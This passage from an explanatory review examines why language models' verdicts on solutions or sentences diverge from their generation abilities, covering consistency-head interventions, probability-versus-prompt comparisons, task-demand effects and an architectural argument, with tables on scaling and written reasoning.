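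A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and attention heads in each layer carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the models' verdicts depended heavily on what they call *consistency heads*, in the lower and middle layers. One of these, in layer 12 of the 28 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, links the digits of the two stated totals strongly when they match and weakly when they don't. When both totals are 16, it detects no mismatch, because it doesn't compare either total with 5 + 8.

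To test this, the researchers recorded the activity of six consistency heads while the model read a solution with an error only in the equation. They then amplified this activity about threefold and substituted it for the heads' normal activity when the model read a solution with the same error in both places. Changing only these six heads made the model reject many more of the faulty solutions.

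The researchers also trained probes to read the correct sum from each layer's signals. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed about earlier tokens, but nothing from the layers above. A sum that becomes available only near the top therefore can't be used for a comparison in the middle layers.

In the last experiment, the researchers copied the signal from layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's total and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on solutions with the error in both places rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss of accuracy when the error was only in the equation. Similar changes helped the other models, though Llama improved less.

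The change probably works because all the totals lie between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always 1, and at that point the upper layers are predicting the next digit, which should be 3. Adding that prediction to the written 6 makes 16 look partly like 13, and the consistency heads then detect a mismatch with the final answer. If so, the change gave the existing comparison better information rather than creating a new ability to check sums.

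Of the four explanations, this one has the best experimental support, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the verdicts change. It is also the narrowest, covering only one-digit addition, small models and one-word verdicts. The differences between models fit it only loosely, because the probes had some success in the middle layers of both Phi-3-Mini, which caught the most repeated errors, and Qwen-2.5-Math, which caught the fewest. The study doesn't show that a model judging whether a review mentions legroom has the same problem.

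If this explanation is correct, writing out the sum should help a model check it. When the model writes "5 + 8 = 13" before giving its verdict, the sum becomes part of the text and enters the network at the lowest layer, so the consistency heads can then compare it with 16.

### The demands of the question

A model can also give a wrong verdict because it has trouble with the question. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the probabilities a model assigns to sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" with its answers to questions about them, the same two measures that Song, Mahowald and Hu later used. To answer a question, the model has to interpret it, apply what it has learned about grammar and express the result as "Yes" or "No", and it can fail at any of these steps.

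They tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence, using 384 simple statements and 222 recent news items
- choosing the likelier of two last words, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the" (395 pairs)
- judging single sentences as good or bad English (735 pairs, one sentence at a time)
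- choosing the better sentence of each pair when both are in the prompt

On each task, the study compared the direct probabilities with three wordings of a question or instruction. The probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Agreement between the two methods weakened as the task and the wording moved further from next-word prediction.

Part of the disadvantage on single sentences comes from the scoring. The direct method only has to rank two sentences, and a model can rank them correctly but output "yes" for both. Having the model choose between two sentences is a fairer comparison. Models that scored above chance improved on that task, but the direct probabilities generally did better.

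Hu and Levy compare this to the distinction linguists draw between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a particular occasion). On this view, a failed judgement can understate what a model knows, because its probabilities separate good sentences from bad ones even when its answers don't. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they cite, rejects the distinction for language models. He argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, and that extra time can't help it correct a mistake, as it might help a person. But models correct some of their mistakes when they can write out their reasoning first, which in effect gives them more time.

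This method has limited use for checking descriptions. Comparing two versions of a sentence can show whether a model has learned a grammatical rule, but there is no obvious pair of texts for testing whether it can recognize that a review "mentions lack of legroom". Someone who needs a thousand reviews sorted also needs the model's answers to be correct, regardless of what information its probabilities contain.

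Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, extended this idea by comparing language models to developing children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the name, so a test that requires speech would miss what they know. They predicted that extra task demands would likewise hurt weaker models more than stronger ones.

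The study tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them tuned for conversation. Two tasks compared probabilities read directly from the models with the models' answers to a question. The other two compared choosing between given answers with producing one. In one problem from the second pair, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

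| Task | Less demanding test | More demanding test | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a word | Probability | Question | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Grammar | Probability | Question | Yes (p = 0.046) |
| Number patterns | Choosing | Producing | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Problems with a tempting wrong answer | Choosing | Producing | Not significantly |

The p-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if size made no difference. The Pythia models, which had much less training data than the others, were an exception on several tasks. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo-7B on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. The less demanding test revealed the ability earlier on both tasks.

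Lucky guesses could explain some of the result for choosing and producing, because they raise weaker models' scores more, as with the commercial models in *The Future of Facts*. The comparisons between probabilities and questions don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

Task demands can explain a gap in either direction. Producing an answer is more demanding than choosing one, which favours the validator, but answering a question about a text is more demanding than assigning the text a probability, which favours the generator. The explanation is therefore hard to refute unless researchers decide in advance which task is harder. Hu and Frank also suggest that models did badly at choosing answers in *The Generative AI Paradox* because some of the wrong options were deliberately difficult.

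### Training that rewards fluent text

One untested suggestion in *The Generative AI Paradox* is that generative training directly rewards a model for reproducing text like its training data, and rewards understanding only where it helps the model do that. For example, a model that predicts 99 words of a 100-word summary well but gets one name wrong has still done most of what its training rewards, while a validator has to notice the wrong name.

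In *The Future of Facts*, models trained only to predict statements learned to verify invented facts before they could generate them. OLMo-7B also got better at answering Hu and Frank's question about the next word as its training continued, although that training consisted only of predicting text. These later results count against a simple version of the explanation, in which training on text prediction improves writing at the expense of judgement.

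Some evidence suggests that the kind of training matters. Jiang and colleagues found that most models, except those in the Flan family, were no better at choosing among their own answers than at generating them. Flan-T5 first learned by filling in missing stretches of text rather than continuing it. But it also has a different architecture and was trained extensively to follow instructions, so the cause is unclear. The Flan-T5 models that Hu and Levy tested still generally did worse when answering questions than their probabilities would suggest.

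Chen and colleagues trained some models to judge solutions and others to solve problems. Training in judging improved the models' judging more reliably than training in solving did. The models trained to judge also wrote shorter solutions. The largest used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 for the version trained to solve, and was about as accurate. Chen and colleagues think this was because it had become better at recognising when a solution was likely to be wrong. Its solutions may also have stayed short because its training never rewarded long ones.

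These experiments don't test the claim about fluency, because Chen and colleagues rewarded correct answers and not natural-sounding text.

### An architectural divide

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that the gap comes from the way language models are built and trained, and that making them larger won't close it. In the opening example, Claude Sonnet 4 answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, it explains the method correctly, and even gets the same comparison right as a worked example. The argument has three steps:

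1. A model's representation of a symbol is an average over all its uses. "9.11" can be a date or a software version as well as a number. When LLaMA2-7B-chat continued the phrase "9.11 is a", its suggestions included "day" and "tragedy", while for "9.9 is a" they included "number" and "decimal".
2. The parts of the network that would have to produce the answer to 43 × 78 can't multiply exactly. Training therefore makes them store patterns that link particular problems to particular answers.
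3. Training treats an explanation of multiplication and a solved multiplication as two more texts to predict. It includes nothing that makes the model use the explanation to do the calculation.

For the third step, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an explanation of the method, as an equation and as a sentence containing the result. Inside LLaMA2-7B-chat, the explanations formed groups well away from the equations and the result sentences. But explanations are mostly words and equations mostly digits, so they would probably form separate groups even in a model that followed its own explanations perfectly. Zhang also only measured distances, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues changed a model's internal signals and observed its verdicts.

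The second step contains a mistake. Zhang cites a proof that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ unless it writes out intermediate steps. TC⁰ is roughly the set of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Zhang places multiplication outside this class, but multiplying whole numbers is known to be in it. The proof therefore doesn't rule out exact multiplication without intermediate steps, although a model may still fail to learn it.

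People don't usually multiply 43 by 78 in a single step either. They remember the products of single digits and write down intermediate results, and a model can do the same. Zhang accepts that written steps add computing power, and cites a proof that a transformer that writes enough of them can solve any problem that a circuit of matching size can. But Zhang says these steps bypass the limitation rather than cure it. A person with pencil and paper is also bypassing a limitation, so the difference hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a model can follow a rule it has stated.

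*A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) proves a related result for an artificial language whose texts have an overall structure. Without a working memory, a model needs a context that grows in proportion to the text just to match some simple statistics of the whole. With a working memory where it can write and read notes, it can reproduce the language exactly. The memory it needs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so making a text 1,000 times longer adds only a fixed amount. In experiments, transformers trained to write such notes matched the language. The result concerns producing text, not judging it, but it shows how much written notes can increase what the same kind of network can do.

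Some results from reasoning models are also hard to reconcile with a strong version of Zhang's argument. Zhang notes that these models solve a puzzle that earlier models got wrong: if Alice has four sisters and one brother, how many sisters does her brother have? (The answer is five, including Alice.) In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had to fill gaps in proofs based on a list of equations. Gemini 3 Pro Preview filled one gap with 35 steps, each citing one of the problem's 46 equations. A model that only imitated the look of a proof would be very unlikely to do that.

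Accuracy in that study still fell sharply as the gaps grew. This is consistent with Zhang's account, but small errors that add up over many steps would produce the same pattern. Zhang is right that language models do arithmetic inefficiently. By the paper's estimate, multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes about 100 operations on an ordinary processor and about a trillion in a language model, so it makes sense to have the model write a program instead.

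Zhang predicts that explanations and calculations will remain separate inside reasoning models. If they do, and the models still follow procedures well, the separation can't be why a model fails to carry out its own rules.

### Larger models and written reasoning

The four explanations lead to different expectations. Some of the entries below are inferences, because the researchers did not always state a prediction.

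| Explanation | Larger models | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The answer comes too late | No clear prediction, since extra layers could help or not | The gap shrinks if the model writes the answer before its verdict |
| Demands of the question | The gap shrinks | The gap shrinks if reasoning helps the model interpret the question |
| Training for fluent text | The gap shrinks, according to *The Generative AI Paradox* | The gap shrinks if training has also rewarded checking |
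| Architectural divide | The gap remains | The gap shrinks for short procedures |

Results by model size mostly favour the explanation based on task demands. The next table shows how many points the models Jiang and colleagues tested gained by picking their best answer instead of taking one at random.

| Model | Trivia | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | −16.9 | −0.6 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | +1.4 | 0.0 |
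| LLaMA-2 70B | +3.2 | +2.2 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | −2.3 | −3.6 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Choosing among their answers lowered the smallest models' scores and raised the largest models' scores by a few points. The researchers scored an unusable reply as if the model had chosen its worst answer, which penalises models that struggle with the format. But often fewer than 5% of replies were unusable, so this penalty probably explains only a small part of the 16.9-point loss.

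With stronger models, the gap can instead grow in favor of judging answers over producing them. *UQ* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 on very hard questions. From the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy at judging other models' answers rose faster than accuracy at answering. But when most answers to a question are wrong, a model that rejects nearly all of them will usually be right, so some of the improvement in judging may come from stronger models being stricter.

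*The Future of Facts* suggests why the effect of model size on the gap between the two abilities varies by task. It distinguishes facts, which a model can recall or merely recognize, as when someone remembers a name or picks it from a list, from problems whose solutions take less work to check than to find. A larger model may learn a fact well enough to do both, which closes the gap. On a hard problem, the gap may open because the larger model can now check solutions that it still can't find.

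Tests of written reasoning give mixed results. The reasoning models in Mancoridis and colleagues' study rarely contradicted their own examples, but the same was true of several ordinary models. Ejaz and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing GPT-5.2 on definitions of software terms with reasoning on and off. On an even mix of correct and faulty definitions, reasoning would raise the share of right verdicts from about 56% to about 65%, because the model accepted more of the correct ones. But o1 and o3-mini did no better at finding contradictions in stories when Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov gave them more time.

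Reasoning should help most when a verdict depends on a result that the model can work out and write down, such as 5 + 8. It should help less when the model doesn't know how strict to be, as with the software definitions, or has to notice one contradiction in a long story. Researchers could test this directly with the apples problem by having the same model judge each solution twice, once in a single word and once after writing out the sum for itself.
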